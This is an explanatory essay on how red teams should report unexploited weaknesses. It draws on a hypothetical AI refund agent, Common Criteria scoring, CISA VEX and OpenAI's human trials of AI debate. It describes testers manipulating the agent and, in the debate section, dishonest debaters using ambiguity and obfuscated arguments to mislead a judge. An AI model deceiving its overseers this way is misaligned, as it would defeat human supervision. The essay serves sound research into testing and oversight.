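# Reporting the weaknesses that remain when a red-team campaign finds no exploit

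## What does it mean that a red-team campaign found no exploit?

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to learn what a real attacker could do to it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a survey of how AI companies and researchers use the method, traces the name to the US armed forces of the 1960s, where a red team modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour and a blue team represented the United States. Computer security specialists later adopted the practice, and AI developers now use it on their models and products.

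The glossary of security terms kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says a *red team* demonstrates what successful attacks would do and which defences work. The definition does not include certifying that a system is safe. Many red teams finish without a successful attack, and somebody then has to decide how much weight to give that result, which is called a clean result or null result.

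### What a campaign consists of

A red-team campaign is one bounded exercise. NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes a simulated attempt to compromise an organisation's work under conditions that reflect the real world. Before a campaign starts, the people who commission it choose a target, here called the design, which may be a product, a safeguard or a mechanism for overseeing an AI system. They set a goal for the attackers and a success criterion, the observable event that will count as reaching the goal. They also need a threat model, which describes the attackers they are worried about and those attackers' skill, access, time and aim. Finally, they decide the budget and staffing, meaning who attacks, for how long, with which tools and instructions, and how much of the system's internals the attackers can see.

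Feffer and colleagues turned these choices into a list of questions for anyone planning a campaign. Some questions establish basic facts, such as which version of the model the team will attack and which guardrails are already in place. The most important question for interpreting a clean result is whether the team's resources realistically match the adversary's. For example, four people with only a chat window cannot realistically imitate a hostile employee. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the security of AI systems, proposes that teams imitating the most capable attackers get insider credentials, physical access to facilities and full knowledge of how the system works.

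It also helps to distinguish a weakness from an exploit. A weakness is a property of the design that could help an attacker, whether or not anyone can use it. NIST's *weakness* entry includes a similar definition, a condition that could contribute to vulnerabilities under certain circumstances, and NIST defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger to bad effect. An exploit is a demonstrated attack that reaches the campaign's goal. For example, a window without a lock is a weakness even on the ninth floor, where a burglar may never be able to reach it. If a burglar does get in through it, that is an exploit. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction in describing how Microsoft's AI red team records its work, with separate entries for the system, the actor whom the team imitates,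 the techniques, the weakness that made the attack possible, and the impact.

A team can find many weaknesses and no exploit. Judging which of those weaknesses give an attacker leverage is a separate task with its own methods. Leverage here means a gain available now beyond what easier attacks already offer.

### Four results behind one phrase

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent handle refunds. Customers chat with the agent, they can upload photographs of damaged goods, and the agent may pay back up to £100 without asking a human. The shop hires four testers for five days. The threat model is an ordinary customer with a few accounts and no inside knowledge. The goal is a refund on an order that does not qualify for one, and the success criterion is that the payment system records it. On Friday evening the payment record contains no such refund, and the team writes "no exploit found".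 Its notes for the week look like this:

| What the testers did | How it ended | What "no exploit found" means here |
|---|---|---|
| Pleaded with the agent and lied to it in 400 chats | The agent refused or called a human every time, and the payment record agrees | The attacks failed |
| Sent no photographs, because their instructions covered typed messages only | There is no result | Nobody tried |
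| Noticed on Thursday that the £100 limit applies to each chat and not to each customer, and began to work on an attack that used this | The week ended | Time ran out |
| Got the agent to announce a refund in twelve further chats, while the test payment system was offline | Nobody knows whether money would have moved | Nobody could judge the result |

The 400 refusals are the only evidence that the agent resists attack, because the rest of the week's notes contain no failed attacks. The refusals are evidence only about the lies that these four people thought of. How much such failures should lower an estimate of the risk is a statistical question.

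Gaps like the one for photographs are common in real campaigns. Feffer and colleagues found in their 2024 survey that crowdsourced teams under time limits focused on areas where they could succeed easily, and some testers repeatedly returned to the same kind of harm. This could leave areas that took more work to attack completely untested. A large total of attempts may therefore look like wide coverage even when most of them targeted one area.

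A red team's instructions also affect which weaknesses it misses. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then had one AI model generate attacks under 45 versions of the instructions. They aimed the attacks at five other models or copies of the same one, and changed nothing else about the attacker. Changing the category of harm named in the instructions changed the odds of a harmful answer by a factor of about 1.24 on average, while changing the target model changed them by about 1.31. The category of harm therefore mattered almost as much as the target, and the researchers conclude that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that its instructions never named. The exact factors may not carry over to human teams, because the attackers were programs and an AI model scored the answers.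 The conclusion hardly depends on those factors, since it is clear without an experiment that the shop's testers learned nothing about photographs.

A tester who runs out of time on an attack leaves a lead that wouldn't exist if she had never started. The tester who spent her Friday on the per-chat limit had looked at the whole agent and judged that limit the most promising place to attack, so her half-finished attack is, if anything, a reason for more concern. Time limits also vary widely between campaigns. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed for the 2026 paper, they ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and a team at either end of that range can truthfully report that it found no exploit.

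The twelve announced refunds are the most awkward entry, since the team may already have found an exploit without knowing it. Here the team could not tell because the test system was broken. With AI models, it is often because nobody present can tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that AI models work well as judges of simple matters, such as whether a response contains hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, cybersecurity or chemical and biological weapons. They also report that in several operations the Microsoft team had to bring in subject experts to assess material it could not assess itself. A team without such an expert is left with answers it cannot classify as successes or failures.

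Even a well-run automated study can lose some attempts. The instruction experiment was designed to produce 22,500 attacks with responses, but failures in the models' responses left 20,812 for analysis, a loss of about 7.5 per cent. That may do little harm when the purpose is to compare averages, as it was here. In a campaign where a single success changes the verdict, 1,688 unscored attempts would be a serious gap, and a team that counted them as failed attacks without saying so would be misreporting its results.

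### Weaknesses of the design and limits of the set-up

The shop's testers now have to write up what they know, and many testers would put everything short of an exploit under one heading, "Limitations". The list might include these items: the agent applies its refund limit per chat; the team did not test photographs; the payment system was offline on Wednesday; the agent cannot recognise a customer who opens a second account. This list mixes facts about the agent (the first and last items) with facts about the week of testing.

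A statement describes a weakness of the design, rather than a limit of the campaign, if it would still be true had nobody run the campaign. The per-chat limit is a weakness of the design because it would exist regardless. The missing photographs are a limit of the campaign's set-up, which a longer or better-equipped campaign would remove even if the shop didn't change the agent. An engineer can change how the per-chat limit works, but only the person who commissioned the campaign can buy another week or repair the test payment system.

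A report that mixes the agent's faults with caveats about the test can mislead its readers. A manager who sees "photographs not tested" listed as a fault may order a fix for a problem that nobody has shown to exist. If "limit applies per chat", which is a weakness in the agent, is listed as a caveat, the manager may skip it as a routine disclaimer.

Security consultants have a ready-made layout that avoids this. *Reporting*, part of the testing guide from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on testing web applications, outlines a report whose introduction states the limits of the test, such as out-of-bounds areas, broken functions, and lack of time, cooperation, access or credentials. A later section gives each finding a title, a risk level and a remedy. The outline has no obvious place for a half-finished attack, though, which is a gap when a campaign finds no exploit. The per-chat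 limit belongs among the findings, while the one day the tester had to work on it belongs among the limits of the test. A reader needs both, with a cross-reference between them, to understand why the team cannot say how bad the weakness is.

The set-up of a test can also make a design look worse than it is. If the shop had given its testers the agent's source code and an administrator's password, they might well have got the agent to issue a refund, but the shop would have learned little about what ordinary customers could do. A team's access is therefore worth stating even when the team succeeds.

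### Two opposite errors at the point of release

The person who must decide whether the shop's agent goes live can misread the campaign in two ways.

A red-team campaign that finds no exploit does not prove that the agent is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, states that "the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low". It cites earlier research in which bugs often went undetected, particularly when red teams had limited access or resources. It adds that the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available to the model can all change the outcome significantly. A clean result still has some value. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, takes a sensible standard from drug trials, where a test supports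 a claim in proportion to its power to detect the harm.

A decision-maker who reads too much into a clean result may suffer a loss that she believed she had ruled out. At the shop she would lose money, and somebody would notice within days and switch the agent off. Elsewhere the stakes are higher and the damage is harder to undo. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI developers' frameworks for managing severe risks commonly require an analysis of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, or a structured argument for safety, and red-teaming often informs it. An overread clean result can therefore affect a decision about a model that millions of people will use. Even before any loss occurs, the error leads people to stop looking for weaknesses. A shop that thinks it has tested its agent will not pay for the photographs to be tested next month. Feffer and colleagues gave a similar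 warning in 2024, writing that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater", a display that reassures regulators without protecting anyone. Designs also change after the test. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the company's account of its own practice, lists as a limitation that findings from a single moment may no longer fit an updated system.

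The opposite error is to report every imperfection as if it were a breach. Testers have reasons to do this, since a long list looks diligent and nobody gets blamed for a danger they reported. But Bullwinkel and colleagues start from the security maxim that no system is completely foolproof, and they take the practical goal to be raising the cost of an attack, ideally well above what the attacker would gain. By that standard, a trick that takes two days of skilled work to extract one £100 refund is barely a problem. A list that gives it the same weight as the per-chat limit omits the information the decision-maker most needs, which is how serious each weakness is.

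If she receives thirty unranked warnings, she can hold the agent back until all of them are resolved, which will never happen. Meanwhile, the shop keeps paying staff to handle refunds, and dishonest customers lie to staff too. Or she can decide that the red team always writes like this and sign anyway. This second response is probably more common, and it does more damage because she also misses the warning that deserved her attention and learns to discount the next report. Under OWASP's outline, testers rate each finding by how easy it is to exploit, whether working exploit code exists, what access an attacker needs and how motivated an attacker would be. These ratings would at least let her sort the thirty warnings, though there may still be too many to deal with.

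Padding the report with minor faults doesn't help a team that is nervous about overselling its clean result. Twenty remarks about the agent's tone and its clumsy handling of postcodes add nothing to what anyone knows about photographs. A pass-or-fail verdict can also do harm, by making people hold back what they know. Feffer and colleagues cite Wood and Duggan, two writers on red-teaming in security, who insisted that the exercise "is not an audit" and that treating it as one risks reducing what people share about possible vulnerabilities. The shop's engineers may have known about the per-chat limit for months, and whether they mention it to the testers depends a good deal on what they expect to happen to them afterwards.

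## Which unexploited weaknesses give attackers leverage now?

After five days of testing, the testers knew of two weaknesses in the shop's refund agent that they had not turned into an exploit: the per-chat limit and the agent's inability to recognise a customer's second account. Before the agent goes live, somebody has to decide whether either weakness helps a dishonest customer today. Laboratories that certify security products routinely make this kind of decision using a written procedure.

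### Potential, exploitable and residual vulnerabilities

The Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. A developer states which security requirements a product meets and in what surroundings people will use it, and an evaluator then looks for ways to defeat those requirements. Common Criteria (2022) defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can use to violate the requirements in some environment. Most products have vulnerabilities in this broad sense, because most would fail somewhere, for example on the workbench of an attacker who can take them apart. Evaluators therefore work with three narrower terms:

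- A *potential vulnerability* is a weakness that the evaluator suspects but has not confirmed. She needs a possible line of attack in mind, so general unease about the product does not count.
- An *exploitable vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker can use to violate the requirements in the surroundings where the product will operate.
- A *residual vulnerability* is a weakness that nobody can exploit in those surroundings as the developer describes them, although an attacker with more attack potential than the developer expects there could. Attack potential is the scheme's measure of the effort an attack takes.

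The unlocked window on the ninth floor is a residual vulnerability if the building's owner expects ordinary burglars, but an exploitable one if he expects burglars with climbing equipment. He can classify it without having anyone climb the wall, because both definitions depend on what an attacker could do, not on what a tester has done.

Leverage is a narrower idea than exploitability in this sense, because it also depends on what easier attacks already offer.

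### From a suspicion to a verdict

Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) sets out how evaluators do this sorting. IPA, a Japanese government agency for information technology, explains an earlier edition in a plain guide that divides the work into six steps:

1. The evaluator reads the design documents and manuals and marks areas of concern, such as an interface so complicated that its designers may well have made a mistake.
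2. She searches public sources for known flaws in similar products, studies the documents for new ones, and draws up a list of potential vulnerabilities.
3. She strikes out those that cannot arise in the stated surroundings. If only authorised staff can touch the machine, for example, a weakness to physical tampering may drop out.
4. For each remaining weakness she plans attacks and estimates the attack potential they need.
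5. She carries out penetration tests, which are trial attacks on the product, to see whether the weaknesses are real.
6. If an attack succeeds, she recalculates its attack potential from the effort it took and compares the result with the attacker whom the product must resist.

In step three, the evaluator must record why she excluded a weakness so that someone else can check the reason. Common Criteria also requires enough detail about each test for another evaluator to repeat it.

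The evaluator may skip the test in step five if the attack would obviously take more effort than the expected attacker can make. Many residual vulnerabilities are therefore weaknesses that nobody tried to exploit. The evaluator classifies them as residual based on a reasoned estimate of the effort an attack would take, and that estimate can be wrong.

An evaluator can also show that a weakness is exploitable without completing the attack. In an example from the methodology, users log in at unsupervised terminals with a code of four to six digits. They may not repeat a digit or choose a running sequence, which leaves 5,026 possible four-digit codes. A lock after repeated failures limits an attacker to about 60 guesses an hour. Finding a four-digit code therefore takes an average of 2,513 guesses, or about 42 hours.

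The evaluator can do this calculation at her desk, and it shows that a layman with no special equipment can get in within days. A red team that spends four hours guessing makes 240 attempts. If users choose their codes at random, the team has about a 95 per cent chance of finding nothing. It would then have a clean result on a product with an exploitable weakness, and that result would be no reason to doubt the calculation.

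### How evaluators score an attack

Common Criteria measures attack potential by adding points for five factors. The table below shows the points and how they add up for an example attack that takes one expert two months, using public knowledge of the product, easy access to it and standard equipment.

| Factor | Range of points | In the example | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, rising to 19 for more than six months | Up to two months | 7 |
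| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical | Public | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for bespoke, 9 for several bespoke kinds | Standard | 0 |
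| **Total** | | | **14** |

Elapsed time covers discovering the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. "Easy" access means the attacker needs the product for less than a day and uses fewer than ten copies. The expert in the example therefore does nearly all of her two months' work away from the product.

A window of opportunity can also be too short for any attack. If the owner changes a key every week and an attacker needs two weeks to recover it, evaluators assign no points and record that the attack is not possible in that environment.

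The total then falls into one of five categories. Up to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate, 20 to 24 is High, and 25 or more is Beyond High. The example scores 14, the minimum for Moderate.

Whether a Moderate attack matters depends on which of the five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, the developer chose. The two lowest levels require a product to resist attackers with Basic potential. AVA_VAN.3, AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 require it to resist attackers with Enhanced-Basic, Moderate and High potential, respectively.

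Suppose the developer chose AVA_VAN.3. The product must then withstand Enhanced-Basic attackers, who can carry out attacks rated up to 13 points. The attack in the example is rated 14, so the weakness is residual and the product passes. If the developer had chosen AVA_VAN.4, the same product would fail, because it would also have to withstand Moderate attackers, who could exploit the weakness.

The pass at AVA_VAN.3 is also narrow. If the attacker could use the product freely without risk of detection, access would score 0 instead of 1, and the total of 13 would fail the product. The total would be 11 if the expert needed one month instead of two, or if a proficient person rather than an expert could do the work in two months. Two competent evaluators might disagree on any of these judgments.

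Common Criteria describes the point values as "not mathematically proven" and allows them to be adjusted to the type of technology. Evaluators may also pick values between those in the table when a case falls near a boundary. The total is best read as an organised expert judgement. Because evaluators must report the five values for every exploitable or residual vulnerability, a reader who disagrees with one can change it and add up the points again, which is not possible with a bare statement that an attack "would be difficult".

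The method is still in use. ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security; Part 3* (2025), a specification from a European standards body, lists the 2022 methodology as a binding reference. Common Criteria's *Errata Interpretation CC CEM 2022* (2025) collects corrections to the 2022 documents, so anyone scoring a real product should also consult it.

A weakness can have several scores, because there is usually more than one way to attack it. IPA gives two examples. In the first, an expert adapts a published attack tool within two weeks, and the attack scores 12 (2 points for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for the modified tool). In the second, a proficient person downloads a tool that already works and succeeds within a day, and the attack scores 3. A product that has to resist only Basic attackers passes in the first example and fails in the second.

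IPA therefore tells evaluators to score every attack they can think of, and the product has to withstand all of them. A red team that spent a week on one difficult attack has learned how much effort that attack takes. If an easier attack exists, the team can infer little from that experience about how hard the weakness is to exploit.

### What the points leave out

The scoring method treats each attack separately, which Common Criteria warns can mislead. Vulnerabilities that each look hard to exploit may deserve a lower difficulty rating in combination, because one weakness can make another easier to use. The methodology has no formula for adjusting the score, so evaluators have to notice the combination and work out how difficult the combined attack would be.

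Common Criteria is more specific about products built from parts that evaluators have already examined. The evaluator of the combined product takes the list of residual vulnerabilities for each part and checks whether the reason for setting each one aside still holds. For example, someone may have dismissed a weakness in an operating system because it affected a service that was switched off. If the combined product switches that service on, the evaluator has to reconsider the weakness. The evaluator also looks for pairs of weaknesses, one in each part, that an attacker could exploit only in combination.

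The points also don't measure what the attacker would gain. Common Criteria says that a highly motivated attacker is likely to acquire the skill and resources he needs. But it leaves motivation out of the table because, except at the extremes, nobody can derive the probability of an attack from motivation, and because the value of an asset depends on who is judging.

That is a reasonable choice for certification, because the same firewall may protect a bakery and a bank, and the evaluator can't know what each buyer keeps behind it. But the people who commission a red-team campaign usually know what reaching its goal would be worth. At the shop, a successful attack on one chat is worth at most £100. A team that knows this can ask whether an attack would be profitable as well as whether an attacker could carry it out.

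### The Swedish rule on reporting residual vulnerabilities

CSEC, which runs the Common Criteria scheme in Sweden, has narrowed what evaluators need to report. Its *Scheme Note 22* (2022) requires them to report only the residual vulnerabilities in the next category above the attacker the product must resist. At AVA_VAN.2, for example, the product must resist Basic attackers, so a Swedish evaluator must report weaknesses that an Enhanced-Basic attacker could exploit but may leave out those that would require a stronger attacker.

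CSEC's reason is that evaluators typically don't recognise the more demanding vulnerabilities. Evaluators following the procedure tend to disregard attacks two or more categories above the required level, because these are clearly beyond what the expected attacker could do. A list of these weaknesses would contain only those the evaluator happened to notice, but a reader could easily mistake it for the result of a proper search.

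The rule can leave the 14-point attack out of the report. At AVA_VAN.3, Moderate is the next category up, so the evaluator reports the weakness. At AVA_VAN.2, Moderate is two categories up, so she may omit the weakness even if she knows exactly how the attack would work. If she had scored the same attack at 13, she would have had to report it. The buyer with the less demanding certificate, whose product was examined less thoroughly, therefore learns less about the same weakness.

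The international Common Criteria methodology is stricter. At AVA_VAN.2, it requires evaluators to report as residual any vulnerabilities that only an attacker with Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High attack potential could exploit. The two rules produce the same report only if evaluators find no vulnerabilities in the higher categories. CSEC's assumption may be fair for a routine low-level evaluation, but it is a poor one for a red team, whose members often look for difficult attacks and know a good deal about the ones they failed to complete.

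An omitted weakness can also cause trouble later. An evaluator of a combined product starts from the residual vulnerabilities that earlier evaluators reported, so she cannot recheck one they left out. Attacks may also become easier over time, which can bring a Moderate attack within reach of weaker attackers. For a red team, the Swedish rule makes sense as a limit on what the team has to search for, but not on which known weaknesses it reports.

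### Reasons that somebody can check

Some weaknesses are harmless simply because the faulty part is missing from the finished product or nothing ever uses it, rather than because an attack would take too much effort. Software suppliers often have to deal with this because their products contain components that other people wrote. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, customers want to know whether it affects the product they bought.

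A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) document answers that question. *Minimum Requirements for VEX* (2023), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes VEX as a way to indicate a product's status with respect to a vulnerability. The *VEX one page summary*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes its purpose as saving users the work of investigating vulnerabilities that do not affect their product.

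CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) provides four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed and under investigation. A supplier who chooses "not affected" can add one of five standard reasons. The table lists each reason, the checks that CISA's examples suggest for it, and how it could stop being true.

| Reason for "not affected" | What a reader could check | What could make it untrue |
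|---|---|---|
| The component is not in the product | The product's list of contents | An update adds the component |
| The component is present but the vulnerable code is not | The component's version, or the finished program | A different version contains the code |
| The vulnerable code never runs | Every route by which the program could call it | A new feature calls it |
| The attacker cannot control the vulnerable code | Who supplies its inputs and who can change the settings | A changed setting lets outside input reach it |
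| A built-in protection blocks the attack | Whether the protection stops the known attacks, and who can switch it off | Somebody weakens or removes the protection |

All five reasons are claims about the product that a determined customer could test, which makes them more useful than a general assurance that exploitation is unlikely. For instance, a supplier whose product contains no Java code can say that the product does not include Log4j, a Java component in which researchers found a serious flaw. Anyone who can inspect the product can check this.

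The last reason in the table explicitly depends on another protection, and CISA's examples show that other reasons can too. Two of the examples concern EternalBlue, an attack on a flaw in how Windows computers share files over a network. In one, the product keeps the relevant network ports closed and the user cannot open them, so an attacker has no control over the vulnerable code. In the other, the port is open but a built-in firewall blocks access to it. Both products still contain the flaw, so customers need to know whether they are relying on a setting or a firewall.

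A similar dependence can arise when vulnerable code never runs. In one of CISA's examples, a supplier repairs a program but keeps the old version in case the repair causes problems. The old version does no harm while unused, but its vulnerability matters again if an operator goes back to it. CISA also warns against assuming that a program has only one execution path, because an attacker may be able to divert the program to another.

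VEX has limits as a model for red-team reports. A status is the author's assertion, and CISA leaves readers free to reject it. The 2022 document makes giving a reason for a "not affected" status optional, and its list of five reasons is explicitly not exhaustive. It also excludes chained attacks that involve future or unknown risks, so the status gives no assurance that a vulnerability would stay harmless when combined with one not yet found. CISA has since moved the document to an archive for material that may no longer reflect current policy.

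The status "under investigation" is also useful, since it lets a supplier admit that nobody knows yet whether the product is affected. A red team needs an equivalent because campaigns often end with such questions still open.

### A viable plan that ran out of time

A red-team assessment by CISA (2023) shows how such an open question arises. In 2022, CISA's red team spent three months attacking the networks of a large critical infrastructure organisation, at the organisation's request. In the first phase, the team tried to reach two sensitive business systems while avoiding detection. It gained lasting access to the network, moved between sites and took full control of three workstations connected to those systems, but it did not get into either system.

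The team had no exploit for entering the sensitive systems, but the assessment still found weaknesses in detection and response. The organisation did not notice the intruders during the first phase, and when the team later staged 13 events to provoke a response, ten drew no reported reaction.

On one of the two systems, one login attempt failed for reasons the team could not determine, and another stopped at a request for multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity in addition to the password. The phase ended before the team could try possible ways around that request. For the other system, the team had what CISA calls a seemingly viable plan that started from an administrator's workstation it already controlled, but the team ran out of time to try it.

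Multifactor authentication stopped a real attempt, and CISA lists it among the organisation's strengths. This counts in the organisation's favour, although the workarounds might still have succeeded. The unfinished plan is much less reassuring, because no defence stopped it.

The team believed it could have reached any machine available to the users whose workstations it had compromised. This expert estimate may be too confident, because the team had already failed to use one existing connection directly and had designed its plan to work around that difficulty. Even so, the estimate gives the organisation a reason to treat the weakness as serious, and the assessment produced no comparable reason to dismiss it.

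Only the testers had a deadline, so an undetected intruder could have continued the attack. In the Common Criteria table, an attack that takes up to four months scores only 3 points more than one that takes up to three months. The organisation had no reason to believe that the attackers it worries about could not finish the plan, so the weakness was unresolved rather than residual.

### Five tests in order

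Five tests restate this reasoning for each weakness that remains after a campaign. They start with facts about the design, which engineers can often look up, and move on to estimates about attackers, which are harder to make. Each test assumes the attacker described in the threat model.

1. *Can the attacker reach the weakness?* He cannot if the faulty part is absent or never runs, or if it sits behind a barrier that he has no way past.
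2. *Can he control it?* An attacker may be able to reach a faulty function without being able to influence what it does. He needs some way to make it misbehave to his advantage.
3. *Can he afford the attack?* The tester estimates time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment for the cheapest attack she can think of, and compares the total with the attacker's means.
4. *Would he gain anything from it?* A successful attack should bring him to the campaign's goal, or closer to it, and be worth more to him than it costs.
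5. *Would he gain more than from an easier attack?* If a simpler attack already gives him the same thing, this weakness adds nothing for now.

If the evidence supports a yes on all five tests, the weakness is exploitable and gives attackers leverage now, even if the campaign never used it. If the evidence supports a no on one of the first three, the weakness is residual, and the tester should record what that no depends on, such as a closed port or an attacker's limited budget. If the no is on the fourth or fifth test, the attacker could use the weakness but currently has no reason to.

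If the tester does not know the answer to one test, she should still apply the others, because a firm no on one of them may settle the matter. If none of them settles it, the weakness is unresolved. Calling it residual would claim a judgement that nobody has made. The affordability test is especially hard to answer for a weakness known only from theory, as in research on AI debate, where two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. If nobody has built the attack, there may be little basis for estimating its cost.

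Suppose the shop's testers had noticed that anyone with an administrator's password could raise the £100 limit. Even if they don't know how much money this would be worth, they can classify the weakness as residual, because the ordinary customer in the threat model has no administrator's password. They would need to judge it again if the shop began to worry about dishonest employees.

The per-chat limit is harder to judge. Any customer can reach the agent and open as many chats as they like, and each one takes only a few minutes. But the weakness is unresolved on the fourth test, because when the week ended nobody had found out whether the payment system would pay a second refund on an order it had already refunded. A tester with a working test payment system could probably find out in an afternoon.

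The second-account weakness depends on the same fact. If a customer can collect another refund just by starting a new chat, opening a second account gives them no further advantage. If the payment system blocks repeated refunds to the same account, a second account might get around that. Until somebody checks, this weakness is also unresolved. The shop should consider the two weaknesses together before it changes anything, because if it applies the £100 limit to each customer, a second account becomes the obvious way to get another £100.

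The fifth test needs care because two equally easy attacks could each seem unimportant given the other, and a careless team might dismiss both. The team should compare each weakness with an attack that it has shown to work and has reported in its own right. When the owner blocks that attack, the team has to apply the test again to the weaknesses it had set aside.

A team that wants to avoid blame could also misuse "unresolved" by putting every weakness under it. The tester can guard against this by saying which of the five answers is missing and what work would supply it. For the shop, this takes one line saying that nobody knows whether the payment system refunds the same order twice, and that an afternoon with a working test system should settle it.

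## What if a weakness is known in theory but no attack has used it?

The shop can settle its question about repeat refunds in an afternoon, but a weakness that researchers know only from theory can stay unresolved for much longer. A team at OpenAI faced one in 2019 and 2020 while testing a proposal called AI debate. The team published its doubts as it went along, so readers can trace how the weakness developed from a worry into a usable tactic.

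AI debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally expert debaters argue before a judge who lacks their expertise. One honestly defends the correct answer to a question, the other defends a wrong answer, and the judge tries to pick the honest debater. Proponents hope that a false argument will contain a flaw that an expert opponent can show the judge. If that works, developers could train AI systems by rewarding them for winning debates, and the systems would learn to answer honestly even when no human can check the answer directly.

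### How the OpenAI team tested debate

In *Writeup*, their account of the tests in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates in which people played every role, with human experts standing in for highly capable AI systems. The dishonest debater was the attacker, and the debate's rules were the design under attack.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems that need little mathematics. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, because if a judge already knows the answer, the team can't tell whether the debate helped.

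The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. It had first planned to compare judges who saw a debate with judges who saw less, such as a single explanation. It dropped this plan partly because its early debates failed even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team also wanted honest debaters to have a clear and systematic advantage, so a small statistical advantage would not have been enough.

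The work went round in a loop:

1. Run debates and see whether the judges choose correctly.
2. If they reliably do, try harder to break the rules, with more debates, harder questions, red teams from inside and outside the organisation, or a bounty.
3. If they don't, state the problem precisely, with practical examples, a theoretical description or both.
4. Design a new rule that deals with the problem and doesn't obviously create another.
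5. Build the rule into the debate in a form that human debaters can follow.

Barnes and colleagues also wrote down what would count as a positive or negative result. A positive result would be a set of rules that reliably worked against the hardest questions and the most devious dishonest strategies they could devise. This would be a clean result after a determined search, but they added in a footnote that even then they might not know whether the rules would hold against debaters with superhuman skill. A negative result would ideally be a precisely stated problem that shows why debate is impossible, at least for some kinds of question. It might also be just one question and a dishonest strategy that reliably wins on it. That would be an exploit, but it would not show whether a better rule could stop it.

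### A fix that worked, and the doubt they published with it

In the early debates, people exchanged free text, and dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the judge away from the weak parts of their case. The team responded by making each round narrow the debate to one disputed claim, so the judge could decide the whole debate on a small point.

In a debate about a melting iceberg with air inside it, the phrase "the iceberg's displacement" was ambiguous because it could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air. A dishonest debater could switch between these meanings when challenged on different parts of the argument. With only 250 characters per argument, the honest debater struggled to explain the trick to a judge.

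The team responded by introducing cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, who doesn't know which part of the argument has since been attacked. The dishonest debater must then either commit to one meaning, which gives the honest debater a definite claim to refute, or give inconsistent answers, which the honest debater can show to the judge. Human debaters can't be copied, so the team devised substitutes, such as a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate.

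Cross-examination extended what debate could achieve in a mathematical model and looked promising in several practical examples, and the team had a general argument for why it should help. No debater had defeated it. Barnes and colleagues still wrote that "it seems possible that there's a dishonest strategy that breaks it", probably one that used evasion and inconsistency.

The sentence is useful because it shows where an attack might come from, so somebody who wanted to test the rule further would know where to begin. The same passage describes an obstacle to such an attack, which is that a debater vague enough to escape cross-examination must still make specific claims to win the argument. A warning that unknown attacks may exist would apply to any design and wouldn't help anyone plan the next test.

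The account also lists current concerns, one of which turned out to matter more than the doubt about cross-examination. Real debaters have limited time and ability. If a dishonest debater made an argument too long or confusing for either side to follow, the honest debater might not know which part to challenge, and under the rules an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it.

The team had already seen this happen once, when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction the two jets must reach equally far, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side had an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure. The honest side was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't say where. The evidence was still only theory and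 one incident, so the weakness was unresolved, and the team named it as the next problem to work on.

### Flaws that neither side can find

By December 2020 the weakness was known as the obfuscated-arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are wrong and neither debater can tell which ones. The honest debater may have good independent reasons to reject the conclusion but can only tell the judge that the argument probably contains a mistake somewhere.

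Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number. A mathematical test can show that the number has prime factors without finding them. Someone who claims that it has none must therefore be wrong, but an opponent would have to find a factor to show exactly where the claim fails, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. They add that this example would probably not cause trouble in a debate, because a judge could learn to recognise it. They were concerned about arguments that look just like honest ones.

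Narrowing the debate doesn't help a debater who doesn't know where the flaw is. Suppose an argument splits in two at each of ten rounds, giving 1,024 small steps, one of which is false. A debater who knows which step is false can lead the judge to it in ten moves, but one who guesses at every split will reach it on average once in 1,024 debates. In the rest, the judge ends up looking at a correct step.

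The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones are long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of the honest arguments for two of their physics questions. One had about 30 claims when less than half of it was complete, and an error in any of many claims could have undermined the whole argument. A dishonest debater can object that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, which is the same objection an honest debater makes to an obfuscated argument.

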